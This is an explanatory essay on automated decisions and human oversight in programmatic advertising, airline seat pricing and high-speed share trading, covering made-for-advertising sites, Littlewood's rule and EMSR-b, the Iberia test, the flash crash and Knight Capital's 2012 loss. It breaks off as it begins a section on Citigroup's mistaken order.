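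The problem is that purchases vary enormously compared with the effect of an ad. In one of their illustrations, an average customer spends $7 with a standard deviation of $75, the campaign costs 14 cents per person, and the retailer keeps half of each sale as profit. The campaign breaks even if it adds 28 cents of sales per person and earns a 25% return if it adds 35 cents. To tell these apart, an experiment has to detect a difference of 7 cents. With the conventional 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

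15.7 × (75 ÷ 0.07)² ≈ 18 million people,

or 36 million in total. Showing that the ads sell anything at all, a difference of 35 cents, takes about 1.4 million.

Automated ad buying has therefore lasted since 2009 with quick feedback on clicks but poor feedback on sales. The software learns efficiently from clicks, which are a substitute for the sales the advertiser wants.

### Made-for-advertising sites

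Some website owners learned to exploit these substitutes. A made-for-advertising site buys visitors through clickbait links, then shows them recycled articles crowded with ads that refresh every few seconds. In ANA's study, such sites accounted for 21% of impressions and 15% of spending. Their share of each advertiser's spending ranged from 0.13% to 42%.

Bidding software favoured these sites because they did well on everything it measured. The ads were usually visible on the screen, the visitors were real people, and the impressions cost 25% less than elsewhere. But Jounce Media, a research firm that ANA cites, found that ads on these sites were at least 50% less likely to receive credit for a sale. Even a suspicious employee who typed in a site's address might have missed the trick, because many of the sites removed most of their ads for direct visitors and filled the page with ads for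 people who came through a link.

Jounce estimates that the sites grew from about 5% of web ad auctions in early 2020 to nearly 30% by mid-2023. An ANA survey found that before an outside audit released its first results in June 2023, only 46% of the media professionals surveyed knew of the sites and 8% of companies tracked their spending on them. The audit alerted most buyers to the problem after about three years of growth.

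Fraud was a smaller loss. Advertisers call it invalid traffic, and it includes views by bots and hijacked devices. It accounted for 0.69% of the spending in the study, or just under $1 million. This is probably lower than normal, because several companies had already filtered the traffic and the participants were unusually careful. In a separate poll of 29 companies, the average was about 2%. Advertisers can often get refunds for invalid traffic, but they have no such claim for impressions on made-for-advertising sites, which are usually genuine.

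ANA found that 36 cents of each dollar reached consumers in ads that met its quality criteria. Platforms' fees took 29 cents. The other 35 cents went to ads that were off-screen, fraudulent, impossible to measure or on made-for-advertising sites. Some of the unmeasured ads may have worked, so 36 cents is a cautious estimate.

ANA now repeats the exercise every quarter. The latest results, in Digiday's *CTV ad costs rose nearly 20% in Q3 after adjusting for quality*, cover $175.5 million spent by 102 marketers.

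| Share of spending | 2022–23 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Made-for-advertising sites | 15% | 0.4% |
| Invalid traffic | 0.69% | 0.1% |
| Platform fees | 29% | 28.5% |
| Reached ads that met the criteria | 36% | 43.1% |

The fall in made-for-advertising spending looks real. Part of it comes from a shift to streaming television, which has no such sites and now takes 41.6% of the ad spending examined. But even if all the remaining made-for-advertising spending fell within the other 58.4%, it would be only 0.7% of that portion. The participants volunteered to have their spending examined, though, and advertisers who don't check may still be buying these ads. In January 2024, Adalytics' *Are Amazon and other ad tech vendors serving ANA members' ads* still found ads for large brands on such sites. One page showed a visitor 67 ads for the broker Schwab in under ten minutes.

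In the third quarter of 2026, advertisers lost 19.1% of their spending to ads that could not be measured, more than they lost to off-screen ads, fraud and made-for-advertising sites combined.

The industry's replies mostly shifted attention to data. TAG (2023), the anti-fraud body that supplied the study's data, blamed a "garbage in, garbage out" approach in which marketers lack detailed records from the companies that handle their ads. But those records were hard to obtain. Of 67 advertisers that wanted to join the study, only 21 cleared the legal and other obstacles, and three of the largest buying platforms (The Trade Desk, Amazon and Yahoo) did not participate. GroupM, a large agency group, introduced new protections against the sites, and several companies began selling tools to block them. ANA conceded that marketers who want an immediate response might find some value in them.

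Its main advice was to replace exclusion lists with a list of 75 to 100 trusted sellers, since new sites appear faster than anyone can block them. JPMorgan Chase had already cut the number of sites showing its ads from 400,000 a month to between 5,000 and 10,000 in 2017, with no decline in results. In the second quarter of 2026, according to ANA (2026), the better-performing advertisers used about 19,000 fewer sites and apps than the rest. A quarter later they used about 26,000 more, so the number of sites seems to be a poor guide to their quality.

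### What AI agents do in ad buying

By late 2026, AI agents were planning campaigns and changing campaign settings, while conventional prediction software still made the bids. In *Explaining agentic AI*, Rijo (2026) describes an agent that receives a campaign brief, looks up the available ad space, checks audiences and negotiates a price. These steps resemble the work people did for an insertion order.

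The term "agent" is confusing because the industry also uses it for software inside the auction. In August 2026, the standards body IAB Tech Lab finalized a framework that lets a company run its software inside an exchange's own data centre, which avoids the delay of sending messages over the internet. PPC Land explains that this software can propose changes to a bid or to the list of target audiences, and the exchange decides whether to apply them. Digiday reports that the software consists of tools such as bidding models and fraud checks. The framework's sample configuration specifies half a processor core and 256 megabytes of memory, which is far too little for a large language model.

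Cost would also keep language models out of most auctions. If a bidder called a model once per auction, paid a hundredth of a cent per call and won one auction in 50, it would spend half a cent on calls for every impression it won, which is more than the average price of an impression in ANA's study.

Agents that manage campaigns, a level above the auction, are in real use but still rare. PubMatic, a supply-side platform, reports more than 120 "fully agentic" campaigns since January 2026, according to AdExchanger's *PubMatic Is All In On Agentic Buys*. That is very few for a company with $79.6 million in quarterly revenue, and some of its clients want to review every step. AdExchanger's *How Does Agentic Buying Work In CTV?* reports that staff at the agency InterMedia use Anthropic's Claude to analyse streaming-television campaigns and order changes, but people make the final decisions.

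Digiday's *AI is changing programmatic buying faster than who controls it* reports a 2026 survey by IAB Europe, a trade association. Of 47 respondents, 36 either had no agent in everyday use or had one that people directed or planned with. The sample is small, but the result fits the other evidence.

Agents that change settings make fewer decisions than bidding software, but each decision matters more. A bad bid wastes a fraction of a cent, while an agent that picks the wrong audience or removes an inclusion list affects every auction until somebody notices. The budget caps the loss unless the agent can change the budget. Few companies seem ready to supervise such agents. Of the 38 organizations in the IAB Europe survey that train their staff in AI, only nine cover how to check an agent's actions and when to intervene.

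## Airline seats: automated booking limits and the analysts who adjust them

An airline's software accepts or refuses each booking by itself, using limits that another program calculated earlier. For decades, airlines have paid analysts to adjust the forecasts and parameters behind those limits. Some advertisers are beginning to let AI agents do similar work, changing the settings behind millions of automatic decisions.

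A traveller who requests a seat expects an answer within seconds, so no analyst could consider the request first. Setting the booking limits is less urgent. At the large American airline studied in *Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2021), the software recalculates them once a day, for flights that may be months away.

### Why airlines hold seats back

An airline sells near-identical economy seats at several prices. Each price belongs to a fare class, which may have conditions such as buying 14 days ahead or staying over a Saturday night. Holidaymakers tend to book early and care about price, while business travellers book late and will pay more. At the airline that Hortaçsu and colleagues studied, average fares rose by more than 70% in the 120 days before departure.

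An airline that sells cheap seats to everyone who asks will fill a popular flight before most business travellers try to book. If it holds back too many seats, the plane leaves with some of them empty, and the airline can't sell them afterwards. Deciding how many seats to hold is the core of revenue management, which airlines first called yield management.

### Littlewood's rule

Ken Littlewood, who worked for the British airline BOAC, found the basic rule in 1972. Suppose a flight has 100 seats and two fares, $400 and $160, and everyone who wants the cheap fare books first. For each seat, the airline can take $160 now or wait for a $400 customer who may never come. As *Revenue Management without Demand Forecasting* (2023) states the rule, the airline should sell at the lower fare only when

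*f*₂ ≥ *f*₁ × P(*D*₁ > *s*),

where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the high and low fares, *D*₁ is the number of customers who will want the high fare, and *s* counts the seats held for them. The right-hand side is what the airline can expect to earn by holding seat *s*.

Suppose high-fare demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10. Holding a seat is worth the same as selling it at the low fare when the probability of selling it at the high fare is 160 ÷ 400 = 0.4. This happens at 32.5 seats, about a quarter of a standard deviation above the mean. Holding the 32nd seat is worth 42% of $400, or $168, so the airline should hold it. Holding the 33rd is worth only $153, so the airline should sell it for $160. It therefore protects 32 seats and sells at most 68 at the low fare.

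The airline protects more than the 30 seats it expects to need because selling a seat for $160 that would have sold for $400 loses $240, while holding a seat that stays empty loses only $160. If the low fare were $240, these losses would be reversed and the airline would protect only 27 seats.

If at least 100 people want the low fare, selling every seat at $160 brings in $16,000, while protecting 32 seats for high-fare customers brings in about $21,650 on average. A moderate forecasting error does little damage on one flight. An airline that underestimated high-fare demand by ten customers would protect 22 seats and earn about $20,800, about $850 (4%) less. If it made the same mistake on every such flight, it would lose 4% of its revenue from those flights.

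### More than two fares

Peter Belobaba's 1987 expected marginal seat revenue (EMSR) heuristic extends Littlewood's rule to the many fare classes on real flights. The survey *Operational Research* (2023) describes it as widely used in practice. In the EMSR-b version, the software takes each class in turn, treats all the more expensive classes as one class with their combined demand and average fare, and applies Littlewood's rule to the pair.

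If the airline adds a $240 class with an expected demand of 20 and a standard deviation of 7.5, the rule protects 27 seats for the $400 class, as before. To set the limit for the $160 class, the software combines the $400 and $240 classes, which gives an expected demand of 50, a standard deviation of 12.5 and an average fare of $336. The rule then protects 50 seats for those two classes together. The airline sells at most 50 seats at $160 and at most 73 at the two lower fares combined, and keeps the last 27 for customers paying $400.

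The heuristic treats demand for each class as separate, although someone willing to pay $400 will usually take the $160 fare if it is available. It also leaves out competitors' prices, the airline's own other flights that day, and the software's recalculation of the limits the next day. Airlines accept these simplifications because the full problem is too large to solve. Even the smallest flights in the data of Hortaçsu and colleagues involve over 1.5 million seat allocations. The airline's code had hardly changed in 25 years.

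A connecting passenger's ticket uses seats on two flights, so many airlines use bid prices, which estimate how much the airline gives up by selling one more seat on each flight. In the system that *Outlier detection in network revenue management* (2021) simulates, the software offers a fare only if it exceeds the bid price. If the bid prices on two connecting flights are $180 and $150, the software would not offer a $300 fare for the whole journey because the bid prices total $330.

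### American Airlines

American Airlines began researching the problem in the early 1960s, and it became urgent in 1977, when the company introduced its Super Saver discount fares. *Yield Management at American Airlines* (Smith, Leimkuhler and Darrow, 1992) describes how American split the work into three smaller problems. The first was overbooking, or selling more tickets than seats because some passengers never turn up. The others were deciding how many discount seats to sell and choosing between local and connecting passengers.

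By 1988 a program called Dinamo combined all three. It also identified the flights that needed attention, which analysts had previously had to find themselves. Analysts could then concentrate on those flights, and American estimated that this made them 30% more productive.

American estimated that revenue management had earned it $1.4 billion over three years and expected it to bring in more than $500 million a year after that. The $1.4 billion figure depends on a guess about what American would have earned without the system, since no comparable group of flights went without it. According to INFORMS's *American Airlines*, the work won the 1991 Franz Edelman Award, a prize for applied operations research.

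Donald Burr, who ran the competing low-cost airline PEOPLExpress, also thought the effect was large. MIT OpenCourseWare quotes him as saying that his company made money until American attacked it with its "Ultimate Super Savers", and then lost $50 million a month. Burr had a reason to blame a rival rather than his own management, but his account fits how the system works, because an airline that can limit its cheap seats can match a low fare without giving the discount to everyone.

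### What analysts change

Researchers studied this work at an established airline while it was replacing its revenue management software. One of them worked there as an analyst for three months, then spent over a year in the IT department that was preparing the change. The researchers also interviewed four analysts and read the airline's internal documents.

The airline's software controls ticket sales for more than 6,000 departures a day. If each flight is on sale for 120 days, about 720,000 flights are open at any time. Spending one minute a day on each would take 12,000 hours, or the full working day of 1,500 people. Analysts can therefore look closely at only a small share of the flights, but they can change almost everything the software produces:

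| Step | What the software does | What analysts can change |
|---|---|---|
| Fares | Stores the fares | Set them by hand, after looking at competitors and the market |
| Forecast | Predicts demand and cancellations | Mark trade fairs and holidays, raise or lower demand, exclude data from strikes |
| Limits | Calculates bid prices and overbooking limits | Multiply them, add to them, or set upper and lower bounds |
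| Sales | Opens and closes fare classes | Close a class, or accept someone from the waiting list |

For a new route with no sales history, analysts choose a similar route, and the software uses that route's data until the new one has enough of its own. In every case, the analyst changes a setting and the software applies it to the bookings that follow.

In the old arrangement, one department set fares and adjusted forecasts while another adjusted the limits. The second department could not see the detailed forecasts, so when a limit looked wrong, it had to ask the first to investigate. With the new software, some analysts handle fares and customers' choices in a market, and others handle demand and limits on individual flights. The airline employed as many analysts after the change as before. Some experts there expected better software to eventually reduce the number of adjustments, but the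 researchers doubted it because analysts had become very skilled at spotting the software's faults.

### A live test at Iberia

Zeni (2003) credited analysts, rather than algorithms, with an airline's success in raising revenue. But analysts at the airline described above said they could rarely tell whether an adjustment had helped, because they never saw what would have happened without it.

*Proving the performance of a new revenue management system* (Talluri, Castejon and colleagues, 2009) describes a nine-month test of four systems on live flights at the Spanish airline Iberia. The systems took turns controlling the same flights, a week at a time. One was Iberia's usual mixture of software and analysts. The other three, a prototype built by the research team and two systems from outside suppliers, ran almost without human intervention. All four used the same overbooking limits, so that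 differences in overbooking would not affect the result.

Demand varies widely from week to week, so the team measured growth in revenue per seat from the same week a year earlier. It then compared that growth with the growth on other flights in the same markets, which stayed under Iberia's usual control throughout.

| System | Growth on test flights | Growth on comparison flights | Difference, in percentage points |
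|---|---|---|---|
| Iberia's software and analysts | 16.4% | 14.2% | 2.2 |
| Prototype | 15.4% | 9.4% | 6.0 |
| First supplier | 18.3% | 16.5% | 1.8 |
| Second supplier | 10.8% | 9.6% | 1.2 |

The first supplier had the best raw growth figures, but most of that growth also occurred on flights its system did not control. After adjustment for this, the prototype was clearly ahead and the two suppliers' systems were slightly behind Iberia's analysts.

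The first row shows roughly how much these numbers vary by chance. Iberia's usual process controlled both groups of flights in those weeks, yet the test flights did 2.2 points better. Some of that gap may reflect extra effort, since the analysts knew the company was testing them. Either way, differences of a point or less between systems mean very little, and only the prototype's lead is large enough to take seriously. Even that lead is based on about nine weeks of data and was reported by the people who built the prototype. The prototype might also have taken customers from Iberia's other flights, which would have made its lead look larger.

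The test suggests that an automated system can match analysts on ordinary routes and perhaps beat them. However, it covered ten markets with no connecting traffic, and the team removed Easter from the data because the holiday falls in different weeks each year. Airlines rely on analysts for holidays like this, among other events.

### Forecasts that analysts inflate

Hortaçsu and colleagues had far more data, covering about 300,000 flights on 470 American domestic routes over two years, along with the airline's code and forecasts. They found that three departments shape each price. Network planning chooses the routes and plane sizes, pricing sets the menu of fares, and revenue management forecasts demand. Software using EMSR-b then sets the number of seats to sell at each fare.

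The pricing department sets fares without using the forecasters' demand models. According to those models, many fares are too low, because raising them would lose so few customers that revenue would rise. If the software always offered the cheapest fare on the menu, the fare would be too low by this measure in 98% of the sample. The software does offer the cheapest fare when a flight has plenty of empty seats.

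The forecasters cannot change the fares, so they inflate the forecasts. Higher forecasts make the software hold back more seats and sell fewer at the lowest prices. In the January 2023 draft, the forecasts exceeded actual bookings by 15% on average, and by nearly 25% three months before departure. At the prices the airline charged, 38% of flights were still too cheap by its own models, an improvement from 98%. Some of that improvement presumably came from busy flights, where the software would have closed the cheapest classes anyway.

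The team then estimated its own model of demand for 39 routes and simulated changes to each department's decisions. Removing the fares that looked too low reduced simulated revenue by about 5%, because the airline's models were wrong about which fares were too low. Reducing the bias in the forecasts also lowered revenue, and increasing it by more than half would have raised revenue by less than 1%. The analysts' bias was therefore nearly ideal for the flawed software, although a check of forecast accuracy alone would have counted against it.

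Inflated forecasts do not always help. *Identifying and Responding to Outlier Demand in Revenue Management* (2019) simulated analysts who corrected every wrong forecast perfectly. With EMSR-b, correcting a forecast that was too high raised revenue by 6.4% or 10.2%, depending on the size of the error, but correcting one that was too low reduced revenue by 2.3%. With a modified version of EMSR-b, corrections always raised revenue, by between 2.0% and 9.9%. Whether analysts should correct a forecast therefore seems to depend on the software that will use it.

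The researchers changed their conclusions as they revised the airline study. According to the abstract of the March 2022 draft, teams "do not optimally account for biases introduced by other teams", which implies that the departments were making mistakes. By October 2022, the researchers described the prices as "second-best", with each department's decisions nearly optimal given what the others did. In the version published in 2024, they wrote that the organizational structure can explain the prices. They had moved from treating the behaviour as a failure of coordination to treating it as a reasonable response to constraints. That judgement depends on the demand model and on which alternatives they simulated, so it is less certain than the finding that analysts inflate the forecasts.

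In every draft, a single decision-maker who set every price would charge leisure travellers less and business travellers more, leaving the airline and its customers together worse off. In the January 2023 draft, which could simulate this only on routes with at most two flights a day, the airline's revenue rose by 14% but the total benefit to the airline and its customers fell by 6%.

### Why software did not replace the analysts

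Booking limits can hide demand from an airline. If a class closes after 20 sales, the airline knows that at least 20 people wanted it, but not how many did in total. This is the selective labels problem again. Airlines use statistical methods to estimate what they would have sold without the limit, a step called unconstraining. Bookings are also sparse. The flights that Hortaçsu and colleagues studied sold no seats on 80% of the days they were on sale. *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (2026) addresses the same problem on routes where most counts are zero.

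Past bookings are a poor guide to demand after a shock. When the pandemic emptied planes in the spring of 2020, bookings from 2019 predicted almost nothing. Data from the near-empty flights of 2020 then misled forecasts for 2021. Software cannot easily tell a temporary collapse from a lasting one, so an analyst has to decide which months to leave out of the data.

The software can also make its mistakes worse by learning from them. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006) analysed this problem, which they call the spiral-down effect. Suppose that on the 100-seat flight 60 people want only the $160 fare and book first. Another 30 would pay $400 but will take the low fare if it is still open. The software forecasts 30 high-fare customers, reserves 32 seats for them and offers the other 68 at $160. Eight of the 30 late customers take the remaining $160 seats, and the other 22 pay $400.

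The airline now has a record of 22 high-fare customers. If it uses that number as its next forecast, it protects 24 seats, and only 14 people pay $400. Six people pay that fare on the third flight, and nobody does on the fourth. Revenue has by then fallen from $19,680 to $14,400, although the customers and their willingness to pay have not changed.

A real system averages many flights, so its forecast of high-fare demand would fall more slowly, but it would still fall. Comparing forecasts with sales would not reveal the problem, because the software predicts few high-fare customers and the airline then sells few high-fare tickets. An analyst who remembers that the route used to attract business travellers can raise the forecast and stop the decline.

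Software can also test its assumptions by charging more than its current forecast recommends. *Optimizing Revenue Maximization and Demand Learning in Airline Revenue Management* (2022) compared such a method with a conventional system in simulations. In one case the best fare was $110, but the conventional system charged $50, $70 or $90 about 38% of the time. Those fares brought in less money and provided less information about how customers respond to price. The new method earned more on average and estimated customers' price sensitivity better. This weakens the case that analysts are the only remedy, though the simulated market was far simpler than a real one.

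### AI fare setting

Newer systems use machine learning to replace parts of this process. *Revenue Management without Demand Forecasting* describes a way to generate bid prices directly from past data, without the forecast that analysts usually adjust. *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (2026) reports a several-month live pilot of software that prices the extras an airline sells with its tickets. The software produces pricing rules that people can read, which is useful when regulators ask about fairness.

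Automated fares have caused more controversy than automated booking limits. In July 2025 Delta Air Lines' president, Glen Hauenstein, told investors that AI was helping to set about 3% of its domestic fares and that Delta aimed to reach 20% by the end of the year. The Israeli company Fetcherr, which supplies the software, also works with Virgin Atlantic and WestJet. Three Democratic senators, Ruben Gallego, Mark Warner and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Delta objecting that such software could charge each customer the most they would pay. Delta replied that it had never used personal data to set individual fares and did not plan to, and that its analysts oversee the software. American Airlines' chief executive, Robert Isom, said that using AI to trick customers would be wrong and that his airline would not do it.

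Delta's answer is about personalized prices, which older systems do not offer either. The airline that Hortaçsu and colleagues studied ignored customers' loyalty status when setting fares. Airlines also publish fares through shared systems that give travel agents and websites the same prices, which makes it difficult to charge each customer a different price.

An airline can charge business travellers more without knowing who they are, because they book late. In Hortaçsu and colleagues' simulation, a single program that set prices well without personal data reduced business travellers' benefit from flying by 23% and increased leisure travellers' benefit by 8%. A promise not to use personal data would not prevent this.

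## Share trading: algorithms, speed and loss limits

An airline can recalculate its booking limits overnight, but a firm that quotes share prices may have to change them within millionths of a second, because other firms' software will trade on an out-of-date price as soon as it can.

In the 1990s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most trades. Software now decides what price to quote, when to trade and how to divide a large order into small ones. People choose the strategies, write the programs and set the limits. Those limits are the main way to contain errors, since nobody can check the individual orders.

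### The order book

Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, a list of offers to buy or sell a share at stated prices. Suppose the highest offer to buy is $10.00 and the lowest offer to sell is $10.02. Someone who buys immediately pays $10.02, and someone who sells immediately gets $10.00. The 2-cent gap is called the spread. If several offers have the same price, the exchange fills the oldest first.

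A market maker is a firm that offers to both buy and sell a share. When it buys at $10.00 and sells at $10.02, it earns the two-cent spread in return for being ready to trade at any time. Economists call this readiness liquidity, and a narrow spread is a sign of high liquidity.

The market maker loses money when another firm trades against its outdated quote. Suppose futures on the stock index jump and the share is now worth $10.05, while the market maker is still offering 1,000 shares at $10.02. Its software sends a cancellation, and other firms' software sends orders to buy. The exchange processes these messages one at a time. If it processes an order for all 1,000 shares before the cancellation, the market maker loses 3 cents a share, or $30. It earns about 1 cent a share (half the spread) on an ordinary trade, so it needs about 3,000 shares of ordinary trading to recover.

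Traders call this sniping. A market maker can protect itself by reacting faster or by quoting a wider spread, which makes trading more expensive for everyone else.

### Races measured in microseconds

Ordinary market data leave out failed orders, so for years researchers could see who won these races but not who lost. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) used all of the roughly 2.2 billion messages that traders and the London Stock Exchange sent each other about shares in 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015. Two of the three worked at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which had the legal power to demand the data.

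They counted an event as a race when at least two participants tried to trade on or cancel the same quote, and some succeeded while others failed. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the second sender to have been reacting to the first, which usually meant within about 180 microseconds (millionths of a second) and never more than 500.

The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day between traders trying to reach the exchange first, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. Races took up 0.043 seconds of the average share's trading day but accounted for 22% of trading volume. In about 4% of races, the first loser's message reached the exchange before the winner's, but random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order.

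Six firms won 82% of the speed races, and the loser was usually one of the same six. A firm therefore needs microsecond reactions to win races, but it can trade without them. Firms outside the top six supplied 58% of the shares taken in races, so slower firms keep quoting and accept that faster traders will trade against their outdated prices.

The average race was worth about £2 to the winner. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that races cost investors about half a basis point of the value they trade, or £5 on £100,000. That is too little for a household to worry about, but they estimated that eliminating this cost would reduce the market's cost of liquidity by 17%. They put the total at stake in the world's share markets at about $5 billion a year (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion). They extrapolated the global figure from nine weeks of trading on one exchange, so the British results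 deserve more confidence.

Sniping depends on the exchange handling messages one at a time. An exchange could instead collect orders over a short interval and fill them together at a single price, which is called a frequent batch auction. Being a few microseconds faster would then be worth almost nothing. The time limit in share trading exists only because the firms are competing with one another, since no investor needs a share 10 microseconds sooner. Card payments, by contrast, became urgent because shoppers came to expect quick answers. Batch auctions would still leave the work to software, because a person could not keep thousands of quotes up to date even at a slower pace.

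Trading gives faster feedback than card payments or advertising. Aquilina and colleagues judged whether a trade had made money by the price one second later, and found that the winner lost money in about 20% of races. A trading firm can do the same with its own trades and adjust its programs within the day.

### Automation and the cost of trading

Trading became cheaper as it became electronic, but computers were also improving and competition was increasing, so the trend alone cannot show that algorithms were the cause. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, used a change at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) to separate the effects. Until 2003, specialists on the exchange floor published the best available prices by hand. The exchange then introduced software that published a new quote whenever the order book changed, which gave trading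 algorithms faster information.

The exchange moved shares to automated quotes in groups, so the researchers could compare shares that had them with shares still waiting. Spreads narrowed and market makers lost less to better-informed traders, especially in the shares of large companies. This is good evidence that automation made trading in large companies' shares cheaper. However, it comes from 2003, when algorithms still worked alongside a busy trading floor, so we can learn little from it about the races of 2015.

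### What the NYSE lost when its floor closed

The NYSE's trading floor later shrank. *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2007) describes a change at the end of 2006 that greatly expanded electronic trading. About 80% of the exchange's volume was electronic just before the pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020). Floor brokers still traded for clients in person, and designated market makers, the successors to the specialists, kept trading orderly in their assigned shares, partly by hand.

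On March 23, 2020, the NYSE closed its trading floor because of COVID-19. Market makers worked remotely, but floor brokers could not trade. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) compared NYSE shares with similar shares on Nasdaq, which has no floor, before and after the closure. Both groups went through the same market panic, so the comparison removes much of its effect.

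Spreads and pricing errors both rose on the NYSE relative to Nasdaq. The University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023) puts the increase in pricing errors at 2% to 6%. An average error of 10 cents would have become 10.2 to 10.6 cents, a modest loss of accuracy. The researchers think that people on the floor pass on information that algorithms lack, and Roesch adds that clients can give a broker some freedom to use judgement.

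Studies disagree about whether the NYSE's trading floor improves its closing auction, which sets the day's final price. In *Vestigial Tails?*, Hu and Murphy note that the NYSE accepts late orders through its floor brokers, while Nasdaq does not. NYSE closing prices were more likely than Nasdaq's to reverse afterwards, which suggests that the late orders had pushed them away from the shares' value, and evidence from the floor closure supported this explanation. But Roesch lists auction quality among the things that got worse without the floor. The studies used different measures, and the disagreement remains unresolved.

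Even on the more favourable evidence, the brokers added value by finding buyers and sellers and handling awkward orders, not by reviewing trades. Software went on making its own trades without anyone's approval. Part of the brokers' job is now automatic too. The NYSE's Lichoulas (2025) reports in *NYSE Closing Auction* that since August 29, 2025, floor brokers have entered their special closing orders only through outside software that automates the step.

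### The flash crash

On May 6, 2010, American share indexes that were already down about 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. In *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced the fall to a fund company's sale of 75,000 stock index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The company used an algorithm set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

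This caused trouble because high volume does not always mean many willing buyers. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within seconds or less, were passing the same contracts back and forth. The volume rose, so the algorithm sold faster. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next, and if 50,000 did, 4,500. The algorithm finished selling in about 20 minutes.

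Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. These traders had not started the fall, but they could not absorb the large sale under way because they hold small positions for short periods. The futures price began to recover after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. During the crash, some shares traded for a cent, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

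### Limits on the total loss

In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), against the broker Knight Capital, summarizes the rule's requirements. A broker's systems must stop orders that have an implausible price or size, look like duplicates, or would take the firm or a customer past a preset total credit or capital limit. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

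The limit on the total position is the most important of these, because a cap on each order does not limit the loss from a fault that keeps sending orders. If a firm's software stops at a position of $20 million and the share price moves 10% against the firm, it loses $2 million, whether it built up the position in a second or an hour.

A position limit doesn't catch every fault. A program that keeps buying at $10.02 and selling at $10.00 loses 2 cents a share while holding almost nothing, so a firm also needs a cap on losses or on the number of orders. Many firms also have a kill switch that cancels all open orders and blocks new ones.

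Exchanges also limit prices. Since 2013, American exchanges have prevented most large companies' shares from trading more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes, with wider bands for other shares and at certain times of day. If a share's price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. The whole market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% before 3:25 p.m., and again if the fall reaches 13% before that time. A fall of 20% ends the day's trading. Market-wide halts occurred four times in March 2020.

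Fast trading leaves people too little time to react. A five-minute halt gives them long enough to read the news, find a faulty program and decide whether to continue.

European law has required similar controls since 2018. Under the MiFID II directive, firms that use trading algorithms need limits and a kill switch, and exchanges must be able to halt trading after a sharp price movement. Each exchange sets its own thresholds, so a fall that stops trading in one country may not stop it in another. The UK kept equivalent rules after leaving the EU.

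### Knight Capital

The market access rule had been in force for about a year when Knight, which handled about 10% of trading in American listed shares, lost more than $460 million on the morning of August 1, 2012. The NYSE was due to start a new program for small investors' orders that day, and Knight had written new code so its customers could take part.

The new code went into a program that receives customers' orders and splits them into smaller ones for the exchanges. The code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

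In late July 2012, a technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. When the market opened, the seven servers worked properly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders.

Knight's computers sent employees 97 automatic e-mails containing the phrase "Power Peg disabled" between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30. The company had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

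Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute but only about $115 a trade, so no single order would have alarmed anyone who looked at it.

The SEC found that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the program with the orders entering it. Such a comparison would have exposed the fault almost at once. Knight did limit the price of some orders to within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but the limit did not apply to these 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

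The unwanted positions collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop trading. At that morning's average rate, the account would have passed the limit in less than a second. One trading group at Knight had software that automatically shut down certain strategies when their losses grew too large, so the company knew how to build such a control.

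Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened. Their monitoring screen did not show the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the growing ones came from. While the system kept trading, technicians looked for the cause and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

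Fast feedback limits a loss only if a person or program can act on it. Knight had feedback within minutes, but its loss kept growing because nobody had clear instructions about when to disconnect the system.

Ten months earlier, a trading desk had accidentally used test data to generate real quotes, and Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not review its other systems. Its compliance department had also concluded that Knight satisfied the market access rule. The SEC announced a $12 million penalty and described the case as its first under that rule. In July 2013, Knight's parent company combined with the trading firm GETCO.

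Knight bore most of the cost of the error, which it failed to prevent despite having every reason to. But in 37 of the shares, Knight made more than half of the trades while the price moved by more than 10%, so some investors paid too much and others got a bargain.

### Citigroup's mistaken order

Nobody read the warnings in Knight's case, but on May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading business received hundreds of warnings and carried on. The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed the amount into the field for the number of units. This created a $444 billion order across 349 companies, more than 7,000 times the intended size.

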